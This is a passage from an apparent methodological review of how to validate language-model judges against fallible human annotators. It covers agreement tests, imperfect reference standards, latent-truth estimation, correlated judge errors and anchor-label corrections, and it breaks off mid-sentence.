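Omar and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 by simulation. They generated items with a known correct label and raters who sometimes made mistakes. With 200 items, 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated humans passed the test, as did about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, 88% of the more accurate judges passed.

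They then ran the test with 18 models on text, images, audio and video. Under the default prompt, which had the models reason before answering, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge, the number rose to 95 (47%). The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed on restaurant ratings, and none passed on rating how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer sounded. On loneliness, the human annotators had an alpha of 0.90, and the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

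The judge raised the panel's agreement in 49 of the 71 default passes. Omar and colleagues conclude that in such cases the judge is a better choice than another person from the same pool. Defenders of human labels can therefore accept that judges outperform individual raters, and say by how much, while keeping human labels as the reference.

### Should a judge that raises agreement pass?

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different condition, under which a judge can stand in for a person if nobody could tell from the labels that a model had joined the group. The researchers replace all of one annotator's labels with the judge's, repeat this for each annotator, and compare the alpha of the altered groups with that of the original. They use two one-sided tests, which require evidence that agreement has neither fallen nor risen by more than a set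 margin.

Their judge met this condition on MovieLens 100K, a collection of film ratings (p = 0.004), but not on PolitiFact, which concerns political statements (p = 0.155). In an equivalence test, a low p-value is evidence of equivalence, so the PolitiFact result means only that He and colleagues could not show the judge to be equivalent.

The alt-test and AltRA-Test are non-inferiority tests, which check only whether a judge is worse than humans. An equivalence test also fails a judge that raises agreement, so it would penalize the judge for the result that led people to question human labels. When Omar and colleagues added this condition to their own test and kept the same margin, the share of better-than-human judges that passed fell from 98% to 3%.

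The right condition depends on how the researcher interprets human disagreement. If it is mostly noise around a shared judgment, an AI judge that removes some of that noise improves the labels. He et al. consider tasks where people reasonably see the same content differently. On those tasks, a judge that always gives the usual answer would misrepresent the group. Omar et al. accept this and recommend the equivalence version of their test for such studies, although it needs far more data. With 200 items and a slightly wider margin, it passed only 36% of the simulated judges that were exactly as noisy as the humans.

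They also propose running the ordinary test separately within each group of annotators, because a judge can pass on the whole pool by following its largest group. They tried this on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. Four models passed on the whole pool, but only Google's Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 demographic groups when the test drew panels from one group at a time. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

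This is weak evidence that the three models misread that group. They missed the threshold only narrowly, and testing a model 13 times makes it more likely to fail at least once by chance. Omar and colleagues also advise against using the test when the humans' alpha is below 0.2, and their reported figures put it below that in eight of the groups. Still, the method lets a researcher keep a human reference and specify which humans it comes from.

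### Errors that judges share with humans

All of these tests grade the judge against the labels whose quality is in question, so a judge can raise its score by repeating the raters' shared mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with categories, a judge that always gives the majority label achieves an advantage probability of 1. They call this the optimal judge, but it is the imitator from the earlier example, which got every deceptive item wrong.

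Omar and colleagues concede that their test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators. They did simulate such errors, by choosing one wrong label for each item and having raters pick it in at least half of their errors. When the humans and the judge shared this bias, the test still passed only 2% of the judges that were less accurate than the humans. When only the humans had the bias, the test again passed 2% of the less accurate judges, but it also failed 9% of the better ones.

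However, the simulation tests a milder case than the one the objection describes. Even the noisiest simulated humans gave the correct label at least half the time and the tempting wrong one less often, so the correct label was still expected to be the most common answer on every item. The damage in the earlier example came from items that most people got wrong, and this simulation has no such items.

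Omar and colleagues offer a better reply, using real data from CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that many people have sorted into ten categories, such as cats and ships. Each photograph also has a label from the original CIFAR-10 dataset. They treated the original labels as correct and checked whether their test, which never used those labels, had passed the right judges. The average annotator matched the original label on 94% of the 300 images. The table covers ten models, each with four or five prompting methods.

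| | At least as accurate as the average human | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Passed AltRA-Test | 8 | 0 |
| Failed AltRA-Test | 1 | 36 |

The verdict matched the original labels in 44 of 45 cases. A researcher with only the human labels would not have accepted any judge worse than a person, and would have rejected only one that was at least as good.

This supports the position because it shows that fallible human labels can identify judges that are as accurate as people. But the conditions were favourable. People seldom mistake a cat for a ship, and raters who are right 94% of the time leave little room for widely shared errors. Many of the failing judges also lowered the panel's agreement so much that any reasonable test would have detected them. And the 45 cases come from only ten models, so they are not independent trials. The check shows that the test works on a task people are good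 at, but the objection concerns tasks they are not good at, such as spotting a subtle flaw in a long proof.

### How far the reply carries to preference data

Preference data differ from CIFAR-10H in two ways. The first is that people agree much less. Alpha was 0.88 on the CIFAR-10H photographs, but only 0.01 to 0.12 on the datasets where people chose between two generated images, web pages, videos or voices. The margin grows as human agreement falls, so the test becomes lenient where the labels carry the least information. In simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when the humans' alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed 6% to 12% of the time when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. A pass on the voice dataset, where alpha was 0.01, would therefore show very little about a judge. The only preference dataset above the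 recommended minimum of 0.2 was MultiPref, where annotators compared chatbot replies and alpha was 0.28.

The other difference is more helpful to the position. If the target is what a group of people prefer, their shared preference is what the researcher set out to measure, so the objection about shared errors is much weaker. A validation like the one on CIFAR-10H is also less necessary, and would be impossible for pure preferences anyway.

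But most preference datasets also contain questions of fact. When raters prefer a fluent answer because they have missed an error in it, their shared preference would probably change if they knew about the error. The CIFAR-10H result doesn't rule out this problem, because it comes from a task where raters rarely make such mistakes.

Calderon and colleagues allow for this in their own method, the alt-test. When gold labels exist, such as the answers to an exam, they advise researchers to use them in place of the remaining annotators and to set epsilon to zero. They therefore treat human agreement as a substitute for an independent answer when none exists. The case for keeping human labels as the reference is strongest when it is limited to tasks without such an answer.

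### Judges are not one standard

Anyone who distrusts human labels still has to say what should replace them and, if the replacement is AI judgment, which model and prompt to use. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much that choice matters. They had 18 models redo 37 annotation tasks from published social science studies, such as classifying the political ideology of a text. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses that researchers might examine, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

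Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for cases where the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion. It can happen by accident. The best models led to wrong conclusions on about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models on about half. It is also easy to do on purpose. Using only the models and the few rewordings of each prompt that they tried, a dishonest researcher could have found a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. For 68% of the real effects, some combination gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

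Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions. There was also no obvious way to pick a good configuration in advance, since differences in prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variance in risk that their analysis explained, and the models' accuracy on the task accounted for only 8%.

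Baumann and colleagues also report that 100 human labels alone protected better against false positives than 100,000 model labels. The false-positive rate was about 10% with the human labels, against 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. This comparison is weaker evidence for human labels than it looks, because Baumann and colleagues appear to treat those labels as the truth. They use "human annotations alone" and "ground truth only" for the same approach. A random sample of the truth contains sampling error but no bias, so it was bound to do well. For the same reason, the 31% is not independent evidence that the models are worse than people.

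The conflict between configurations doesn't depend on that assumption. If one prompt yields a significant effect and a reworded version yields the opposite effect, at least one result is wrong. Researchers need something outside the models to decide which to trust, and for most tasks human labels are the only candidate they have.

Human labels also vary with the people who give them, but a researcher can give reasons for choosing one group over another. The experts and online workers who rated the SummEval summaries hardly agreed with each other, and Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could help a judge pass by comparing it with weak annotators. Still, someone who wants to know how dermatologists read skin lesions should ask dermatologists, and someone who wants to know what users prefer should ask users. A researcher has no comparable reason to prefer one wording of a judge's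 prompt to another that means the same thing.

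## The case for measuring humans and judges against a latent truth

Those who favour measuring against a latent truth argue that human labels deserve no special authority when the target is a fact, such as whether a reply contains a false statement. In their view, humans and AI judges both make errors, and researchers should estimate their error rates in the same way.

The argument matters in practice only if a judge can be more accurate than people, and on some tasks a judge already is. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024) compared GPT-4 with human coders at inferring politicians' parties from single Twitter messages in 11 countries. A politician's party is on public record, so both could be scored against that record instead of against each other. GPT-4 was more accurate than the coders in every country and reached 93.4% accuracy in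 the United States.

### How a flawed reference hides a better judge

Medical researchers face the same problem when a new diagnostic test may be more accurate than the established one. They usually describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, work out how these figures change when the reference makes mistakes. For a judge that looks for harmful replies, with *h* as the share of replies that really are harmful, the formula is:

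apparent sensitivity = [*h* × judge's sensitivity × reference's sensitivity + (1 − *h*) × (1 − judge's specificity) × (1 − reference's specificity)] / share of replies that the reference flags

The first part of the numerator covers harmful replies that the judge and the reference both flag, and the second covers harmless replies that both flag by mistake. The formula assumes that the two err independently.

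Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the reference is a human with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The human flags 90 of the harmful replies and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, or 180 in total. A flawless judge flags only the 100 harmful replies, which include 90 of the human's 180, so its sensitivity measured against the human is 50%.

| Judge | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Agreement with the human |
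|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 100% | 100% | 50% | 98.8% | 90% |
| As accurate as the human, with independent errors | 90% | 90% | 50% | 89.0% | 82% |
| Catches all harm but flags too much | 100% | 90% | 55% | 88.9% | 83% |
| Copies the human, mistakes included | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A judge no better than the human appears as sensitive as the flawless one, and a judge that wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless replies appears more sensitive than either. This happens because the reference lowers a judge's apparent sensitivity in proportion to its true sensitivity plus its true specificity minus 1, so a better judge loses more. Subtil and colleagues add a term for raters whose errors are correlated. For the judge that copies the human, that term adds 50 points to the apparent sensitivity, bringing it to 100%.

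A flawed reference can also put models in the wrong order. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) consider a labeller who supplies the reference labels and several models that are right whenever the labeller is, and sometimes when the labeller is wrong. With two possible labels, ranking the models by how often they agree with this labeller reverses their true order. If the labeller is right on 84% of items, a model that corrects a quarter of the labeller's mistakes is right on 88% and agrees with the labeller on 96%. A model that corrects all of them is right every time but agrees on only 84%. Dorner and colleagues discuss an AI labeller, but their mathematics also applies to crowd workers.

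### A fair umpire

Before replacing a reference standard with a new test, researchers have to show that the new test is better, and they can't use the old standard to do that. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, propose three principles. Researchers should look at the cases where the two tests disagree. They should settle those cases with a "fair umpire", a third test that may be imperfect but doesn't favour either of the other two. The umpire may be a consequence of the illness, such as how the patient fares or responds to treatment.

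Disagreements alone are enough to find the better rater. If there are two possible labels and the judge and the human agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those items don't affect which one is more accurate. In the example, the flawless judge and the human disagree on 100 replies. An umpire who is right 80% of the time, regardless of whose label is correct, would side with the judge on about 80 of them, so the umpire's mistakes narrow the judge's lead but don't reverse it.

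A reference that is fair to both humans and AI judges is harder to find than an accurate one. A second human may have missed the same harmful replies as the first, and a second language model may share the judge's mistakes. Consequences are appealing as a reference because they come from neither human labelers nor language models.

The umpire can show which rater is better, but not how good either one is. Some medical researchers tried to learn both by rechecking the disagreements and treating the corrected labels as the truth. Subtil and colleagues report that most writers on this method, called discrepant analysis, reject it because it usually overestimates the new test's accuracy, and that the US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate, though they expect it to be the best choice in some circumstances. Its weakness is that nobody rechecks the items on which both tests made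 the same mistake. In the last row of the table, the judge and the human never disagree, so there is nothing to recheck and both appear perfect. Researchers who have an expert review the disagreements between a judge and its human raters should therefore include a sample of the agreements.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Even without an umpire, a researcher can estimate how accurate each rater is if there are at least three of them. In the simplest version there are two possible labels, each rater is equally likely to err on either label, and the raters err independently. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p* and *q*:

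agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simpler form:

*c* = 2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

Two raters give one equation with two unknowns, their accuracies, so many combinations of accuracies satisfy it. Three raters form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns.

Suppose two equally accurate humans agree on 68% of items and a judge agrees with each of them on 74%. For the humans, *c* = 0.36, so 2*p* − 1 is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6, and each human is right 80% of the time. For the judge and either human, *c* = 0.48. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2*p* − 1 = 0.8 for the judge, so it is right 90% of the time.

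The square root could also be −0.6, which would produce the same agreement figures but make the humans right 20% of the time and the judge 10%. The researcher rules this out by assuming that the raters do better than chance.

Dawid and Skene published the general method in 1979. It handles any number of categories and gives each rater a separate error rate for every combination of true and reported label. It works by repeated estimation:

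1. Start with provisional labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional labels to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, giving more weight to reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two diagnostic tests are enough to estimate the tests' error rates if doctors apply both to two populations with different rates of disease, and each test has the same error rates in both. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, which makes six in total, as many as there are unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two rates of disease).

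Researchers now apply these methods to language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends treating each model as an annotator and using the Dawid–Skene method when the models agree poorly (a kappa below 0.4), when one seems biased, or when items vary in difficulty. It also describes GLAD, a related method that gives each annotator a single ability score and each item a single difficulty score. This advice is sensible for models that make different mistakes.

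### When the usual answer passes for the truth

The calculation relies on conditional independence, which means that once an item's true label is fixed, knowing that one rater got it wrong doesn't make it more or less likely that another did. The earlier example with deceptive items breaks this condition. The first two rows of the table repeat the estimates from that example, and the third adds a panel with two imitators.

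| Raters in the calculation | Estimate for a human | Estimate for the imitator | Estimate for the perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans and the imitator | 86.9% | 98.8% | |
| Two humans and the perfect judge | 86.9% | | 88.0% |
| Two imitators and the perfect judge | | 100% | 80% |
| True accuracy | 78% | 80% | 100% |

In the third row, the calculation gives each of the two judges the other's true accuracy. The two imitators always agree with each other, and the perfect judge agrees with them on 80% of the items. The calculation finds the hidden split of the items that best accounts for who agrees with whom, but the data don't establish that this split is between right and wrong answers. Here it separates the items by the label people usually give them, which the imitators always report.

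Because the method assumes independent errors, it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, and a mistake that raters share counts in their favour.

With a fourth rater, the researcher can test the assumption that the raters' errors are independent. Four raters can be split into two pairs in three ways, and if the assumption holds, multiplying the two pairs' *c* values should give the same product each time. For two humans, an imitator and the perfect judge, the products are 0.33, 0.40 and 0.40. With enough items, the researcher would notice the mismatch and distrust the estimates.

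But for three imitators and the perfect judge, all three products are 0.60, so the panel passes the test even though the estimates are as wrong as they could be. The test can detect when only some raters share errors, but not when nearly the whole panel makes the same mistake.

### Why more judges may not help

Adding judges is cheap, and it would solve the problem if each made its own mistakes. *JABER* (2026) points out that models from the same family, or models with similar training data or prompts, tend to err together, so a panel may offer much less independent evidence than its size suggests. For *n* equally accurate judges whose errors have a correlation of *r*, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges whose average vote would be equally precise:

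effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than two.

The damage is greater if the researcher also treats the judges as independent. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, study this with an Ising model, in which each judge's vote depends on the true label and on the other judges' votes. They prove that in some cases where every judge is better than chance, any method that assumes independence keeps making a fixed share of errors as the panel grows. The best possible method accounts for the dependence, and its error rate keeps falling.

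A numerical example with the same structure shows how this happens. Suppose about 30% of a very large panel of judges flag each harmless reply. Of the harmful replies, 80% are flagged by about 90% of the panel. The other 20% contain a trick that most judges miss, so only about 10% flag them. A single judge therefore catches 74% of the harmful replies and clears 70% of the harmless ones.

A method that uses these two rates but assumes the judges are independent labels a tricky reply harmless because 90% of the panel clears it. It gets every tricky reply wrong, a fifth of all harmful replies, and adding judges only increases its confidence. A method that also accounts for how the judges behave as a group gets almost every reply right. Normally 30% of the panel flags a harmless reply, so a reply that only 10% flag must be a tricky one.

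Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested their approach on real ratings of relevance, toxicity and summaries, with ten models as judges, and it did better than the older methods. But the best possible method in their proof requires knowing how the judges' errors are related, which a researcher without true labels has to infer. Subtil and colleagues cite earlier work by Albert and Dodd in which models with different assumptions about this relationship fitted the same data equally well but gave different accuracy estimates. The numerical example also depends on the tricky replies producing an unusual pattern of votes. If 30% of the panel had flagged them, no voting rule could have told them from harmless ones. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) cites a recent analysis finding that correlation between judges limits what a panel can gain under any rule for combining votes.

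### Models that agree with each other more than with people

The pattern that would mislead the three-rater method appears in real data. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) tested whether AI systems can ask good research questions about astronomy. The systems saw only papers published before a cutoff date. Raters read abstracts of later papers and decided whether astronomers had answered each question, partly addressed it, posed it themselves without resolving it, or ignored it. Two human raters and five AI judges labelled the same 90 questions.

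The two sets of human labels, one of them from a commissioned team of professional annotators, had a kappa of 0.17 with each other. The five judges had kappas of 0.17 to 0.26 with the professional team, so every judge matched or exceeded human agreement. The two newest judges, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions and had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but each had a kappa of only 0.21 with the professional team.

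If these kappas came from two equally common labels, the three-rater method would estimate that the newest judges are each right 89% of the time and the professional team 64% of the time. The real task has four labels of unequal frequency, so these numbers only illustrate how the method would rate the two models as more accurate than the team because the models agree with each other.

They might be right, but Mao also found that GPT-4.1, the judge used in the main study, changed many of its labels when he replaced the category names with neutral codes and kept the definitions. The kappa between its earlier and later labels was 0.57. Its earlier labels had depended partly on what words such as "answered" suggest, and other models could agree without being right if they share those associations. Mao concludes that the categories were too vague for anyone to apply reliably and that agreement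 between models would have overstated the judges' reliability threefold.

The human evidence in this comparison is weak. It covers only 90 questions, and the second human was a non-expert. He was also the first author of one of the submissions under test, though he labelled without knowing which system had produced each question. His kappa with the judges ranged from −0.03 to 0.10. His kappa of 0.17 with the professionals is little evidence of how well two experts would agree.

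One of Mao's checks needed no human reference. He paired each question with the later papers retrieved for a different question, so "ignored" should nearly always have been the right label. GPT-4.1's labels indicated some engagement for 74% of the questions with the right papers and 20% with the wrong ones. The drop shows that the judge's labels depended on the evidence. The remaining 20% is a rough estimate of how often they indicated engagement where there was none, which comparing judges with each other could not have provided.

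*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports a similar ordering for 150 comparisons of research ideas. Two humans chose the same verdict 44% of the time, a human and a model 64% or 65%, and two models 82%. But opposite verdicts were rare in every pairing, occurring in 10% of cases between the two humans and 7% between the two models. Most of the gap in exact agreement must therefore come from differences in when raters declare a tie. A shared tendency in how two models use ties would be enough to make them look far more reliable than two people.

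### Allowing for shared errors

Defenders of a latent truth can reply that conditional independence is only the simplest assumption, and that better methods make weaker ones. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) combine at least three imperfect sets of labels, usually from different models, to study relationships in labelled data, such as whether posts that accuse officials of corruption are censored more often. Their method allows raters to share a cause of error as long as the researcher can observe it. If all the models struggle with long texts, for instance, their errors need to be independent only among texts of similar length. In practice, the method accounts for shared causes using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's content and style.

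Egami and Shin also recommend models from different families, randomly varied prompts and a fourth set of labels to test the assumption. They report good results in a validation study where the assumption held only approximately. They acknowledge that a researcher who does without trusted labels has to assume something about the models' errors instead.

Knowing the shared cause may still not be enough. Suppose the researcher in the example can tell which items are deceptive. Within that group the humans do err independently, and two of them agree on 58% of the items, so *c* = 0.16. The square root is 0.4 or −0.4, which means that the humans are right on either 70% or 30% of these items. The perfect judge agrees with a human on 30% of them. Two accounts fit these figures exactly:

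| | Humans right on deceptive items | Perfect judge right on deceptive items |
|---|---|---|
| If humans do better than chance | 70% | 0% |
| If humans do worse than chance | 30% | 100% |

The second account is true, but the usual assumption that people do better than chance would lead us to choose the first. Egami and Shin build on a theorem by Kruskal that has the same limitation. It lets us recover the hidden groups from the raters' labels, but not tell which group is which. Adding raters or items won't resolve this, but correct answers to a handful of deceptive items would.

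Another approach estimates a range for accuracy instead of a single value. Egami and Shin describe work by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer that allows any dependence between models but requires some outside information about the limits of their accuracy. To apply a simple version to the example, suppose a separate check shows that a human is right 78% of the time. The imitator differs from a human on 14% of the items, so its accuracy is between 64%, if every difference introduces a mistake, and 92%, if every difference corrects one. The perfect judge differs on 22%, so its accuracy is between 56% and 100%.

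These ranges are too wide to show which judge is better, but they are correct and rule out the 98.8% that the three-rater method gave the imitator. They depend on the separate check of the humans.

### Anchor labels

A separate check of this kind needs anchor labels, a small set that the researcher trusts on independent grounds. In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), for example, two language models classified how programmers had used AI, based on comments in their code, and the Dawid–Skene method combined the two sets of labels. Two raters on one set of items are too few to determine their error rates, so the study used 400 human labels to set the starting values. One weakness of this design is that it treats the human labels as correct. Another is that those labels set only the starting values, so the much larger set of unchecked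 labels can pull the estimates away from them.

Another use of anchor labels needs no assumption about the judge's errors. Dorner and colleagues analyse prediction-powered inference, which corrects a judge's average score by its average error on the anchor items:

corrected score = judge's average on the unlabelled items + average of (true label − judge's label) on the anchor items

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 replies from a chatbot. On 200 randomly chosen anchor replies, it passes 82%, but only 75% pass according to the true labels. The judge is too lenient by 7 points, so the corrected pass rate is 73%. The correction is the same regardless of why the judge was lenient or whether other judges are lenient too.

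The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with the truth. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the true labels 85% of the time, its average score for a model can be wrong by up to 15 points in either direction. Two models would have to differ by more than 30 points before the judge's scores were guaranteed to rank them correctly. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so without further assumptions the judge would need to be right more than 99% of the time. In one of their tests, Llama-3 70B was 79% accurate on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and its labels badly misranked the ten best models.

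Judge labels can reduce the number of anchor labels needed, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on the saving. It depends on the correlation *r* between the judge's labels and the true ones. However many replies the judge labels, it can make each anchor label worth at most this many:

1 / (1 − *r*²)

They then show that *r*² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. The judge can therefore at most halve the number of anchor labels a researcher needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

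The saving can be smaller. Suppose a chatbot succeeds on 90% of requests, and the judge is right 90% of the time on successes and failures alike. The judge errs as often as the chatbot, so half of the replies it marks as failures are fine. *r*² is 0.39, so each anchor label is worth 1.64 labels used alone, and the researcher needs about 610 anchor labels instead of 1,000. If the judge were right 99% of the time, about 100 would be enough.

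So the limit doesn't apply to a judge that is more reliable than the model it grades, which is possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. It is harder to evaluate a new model that may be better than every available judge, which is also when developers most need help. The proof covers only unbiased estimates that treat the judge as a black box, so a method that used the content of each request might do better.

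Bisbee and Spirling (2025) consider a "gold standard" sample of anchor labels essential in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, slides for a working paper about labelling in social science. They say that a researcher can make one by hand or rely on a "bleeding edge LLM". They also expect misclassification to overturn a study's conclusions only rarely, which is hard to reconcile with Baumann and colleagues' finding that the best models led to wrong conclusions on 31% of hypotheses.

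Researchers need the sample to find out whether a model's errors depend on the true label, because Bisbee and Spirling give examples of both cases. In one, GPT models identified politicians' parties, their errors were unrelated to the true party, and a standard correction worked well. In another, the models labelled posts as offensive or not, with human labels as the truth. The models were wrong on 20% to 23% of the posts overall, but they missed roughly 40% of the offensive ones and wrongly flagged only about 15% of the others. Bisbee and Spirling warn that the correction may fail or exaggerate effects in such a case.

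A leading model can supply this sample if it makes different mistakes from the cheaper model it checks. Where both models make the same mistake, their labels match, so the measured error is zero and the correction leaves the mistake in place. To check for shared mistakes, the researcher would first have to test the leading model on items with known answers, and those items would then be the actual reference standard.

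### A jury of models as the reference

ContentBench uses models to label the whole reference set. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced it to test how well cheap models do the interpretive labelling that social scientists used to assign to people. Its first dataset has 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research in five categories: praise, critique, sarcasm, questions and procedural remarks. A post receives a reference label only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all choose the same one, and Haman then checks every label.

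The best cheap models agreed with these labels on 97% to 99% of the posts, and several could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars. Small models did much worse on sarcasm, with Llama 3.2 3B matching the jury on only 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts. The reference labels can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, and anyone can repeat the test with the same posts and prompt.

Whether unanimous labels are correct depends on the jurors' errors. Three independent jurors who are each right 90% of the time on a two-way choice would all agree on 73% of the items, and 99.9% of those labels would be correct. Three imitators from the earlier example would agree on every item and be wrong on a fifth of them. A researcher can't tell which kind of jury they have from the number of unanimous verdicts.

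ContentBench has two features that make high agreement easier to reach. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts and then served on the jury, so a post may express sarcasm in a way that these models recognise easily. The unanimity rule also removes the posts on which the jurors disagree, and human coders would probably disagree on those posts too. Haman acknowledges that the results apply to clearly classifiable posts. He doesn't claim that one dataset settles whether models can replace human coders, and he invites later datasets with human reference labels.

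His own audit is the only part of the procedure that could catch a mistake shared by all three models, and he did it alone. The check would be much stronger if a second reader labelled a random sample of the posts without seeing the jury's verdicts.

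## The case that many items have no single correct label

Haman's ContentBench leaves out the posts on which its three jurors disagreed. Other researchers think such items are the most worth studying, because many of them have no single correct label. If so, using the human majority label or estimating a latent true label assigns those items a single correct answer that they don't have.

Aroyo and Welty challenged the assumption of one true label in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report that Aroyo and Welty traced disagreement to ambiguous content, underspecified guidelines and differences between annotators. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) count Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) among the papers that treat disagreement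 as a signal to keep.

Suppose 100 raters have to decide, without any context, whether the comment "You people never learn" is toxic. It is an insult if it refers to an ethnic group and banter if it refers to the fans of a losing football team. Sixty raters imagine the first situation and 40 the second, so the majority label is "toxic", though nobody has made a mistake. A latent-truth method that assumes each rater is right 80% of the time would put the odds that the comment is toxic at about a trillion to one, because each of the 20 surplus votes multiplies the odds by four. More raters splitting the same way would raise those odds further, but would not show whom the comment referred to.

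### Fourteen studies labelled again

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether people and models disagree over the same texts. Three human coders, 13 language models and 165 crowd workers used identical codebooks to assign one of two labels to texts from 14 political science studies. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Alpha among the three coders ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where two coders agreed on 53% of the texts, close to the 50% expected from coin flips.

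The table splits the studies into seven where the coders' alpha was above 0.4 and seven where it was below.

| | Higher-reliability tasks | Lower-reliability tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among humans | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and the humans (without Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' agreement with a held-out human when the other two humans agree | 89% | 81% |
| The same when the other two humans disagree | 66% | 65% |
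| Disagreement among models when all three humans agree | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| The same when the humans are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The last two rows use Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that choose a given label. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. When two of 13 models differ from the rest, it is about 0.26.

Models agreed less with people on the tasks where people agreed less with each other. On the lower-reliability tasks, all 12 of the newer models agreed with the humans more than the humans agreed among themselves. Part of that lead is probably an artefact, because Nakamura and colleagues sorted the studies by the human alphas. An alpha based on 100 texts is noisy, so the lower group will contain some studies where, by chance, the humans agreed unusually little.

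The crowd workers labelled 20 texts from each study: the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The workers were also more divided on the second ten, with a Gini impurity 0.14 higher. But on both groups of tasks, the workers agreed with the three coders less than the models did.

Expertise didn't remove the disagreement either. Five specialists with doctorates each labelled a shared set of 20 texts from one of two studies, one on climate security and the other on fiscal policy. Pairs of specialists agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models had agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models had disagreed. The sample is tiny, but the result makes it less likely that the main coders disagreed only because they lacked knowledge of the subject.

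Those coders were the paper's authors, who had no training or practice for the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. They also wrote the codebooks from descriptions in the published articles, with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, so they may have introduced some of the ambiguity themselves. However, the main findings held for three papers with original, more detailed codebooks, and in three of the 14 studies the coders disagreed with the original annotators no more than with each other.

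### Ambiguous or merely difficult?

When people disagree about a text's label, the text may be ambiguous, or it may have a correct label that is hard to find. Either could produce the pattern in the table. Suppose every text has one correct label, and humans find it 97% of the time on three-quarters of the texts but only 55% of the time on the rest, with independent errors. A judge that is always right would then agree with a held-out human on 91% of the texts where the other two humans agree, and on 66% of those where they don't. These figures are close to the table's 89% and 66%, even though no text in the example is ambiguous.

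Nakamura and colleagues got better evidence by changing the instructions. On one task, about the domestic politics of a country's adversary, the coders' alpha was only about 0.27. The researchers then wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. The same coders and models relabelled the same texts. Alpha among the humans rose to 0.64, and alpha between the humans and several of the recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Because the texts hadn't changed, much of the earlier disagreement must have come from the instructions.

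This was one of 14 tasks, and the people who wrote the new rules also applied them, to texts they had seen before. Some of the gain may therefore come from a shared understanding that isn't written in the codebook. Such an understanding wouldn't have helped the models, though, and most of the recent models also moved closer to the humans. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

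### Reporting a range

Some texts stay ambiguous after every revision. For these, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. The lower end counts every ambiguous text as negative and the upper end counts every one as positive:

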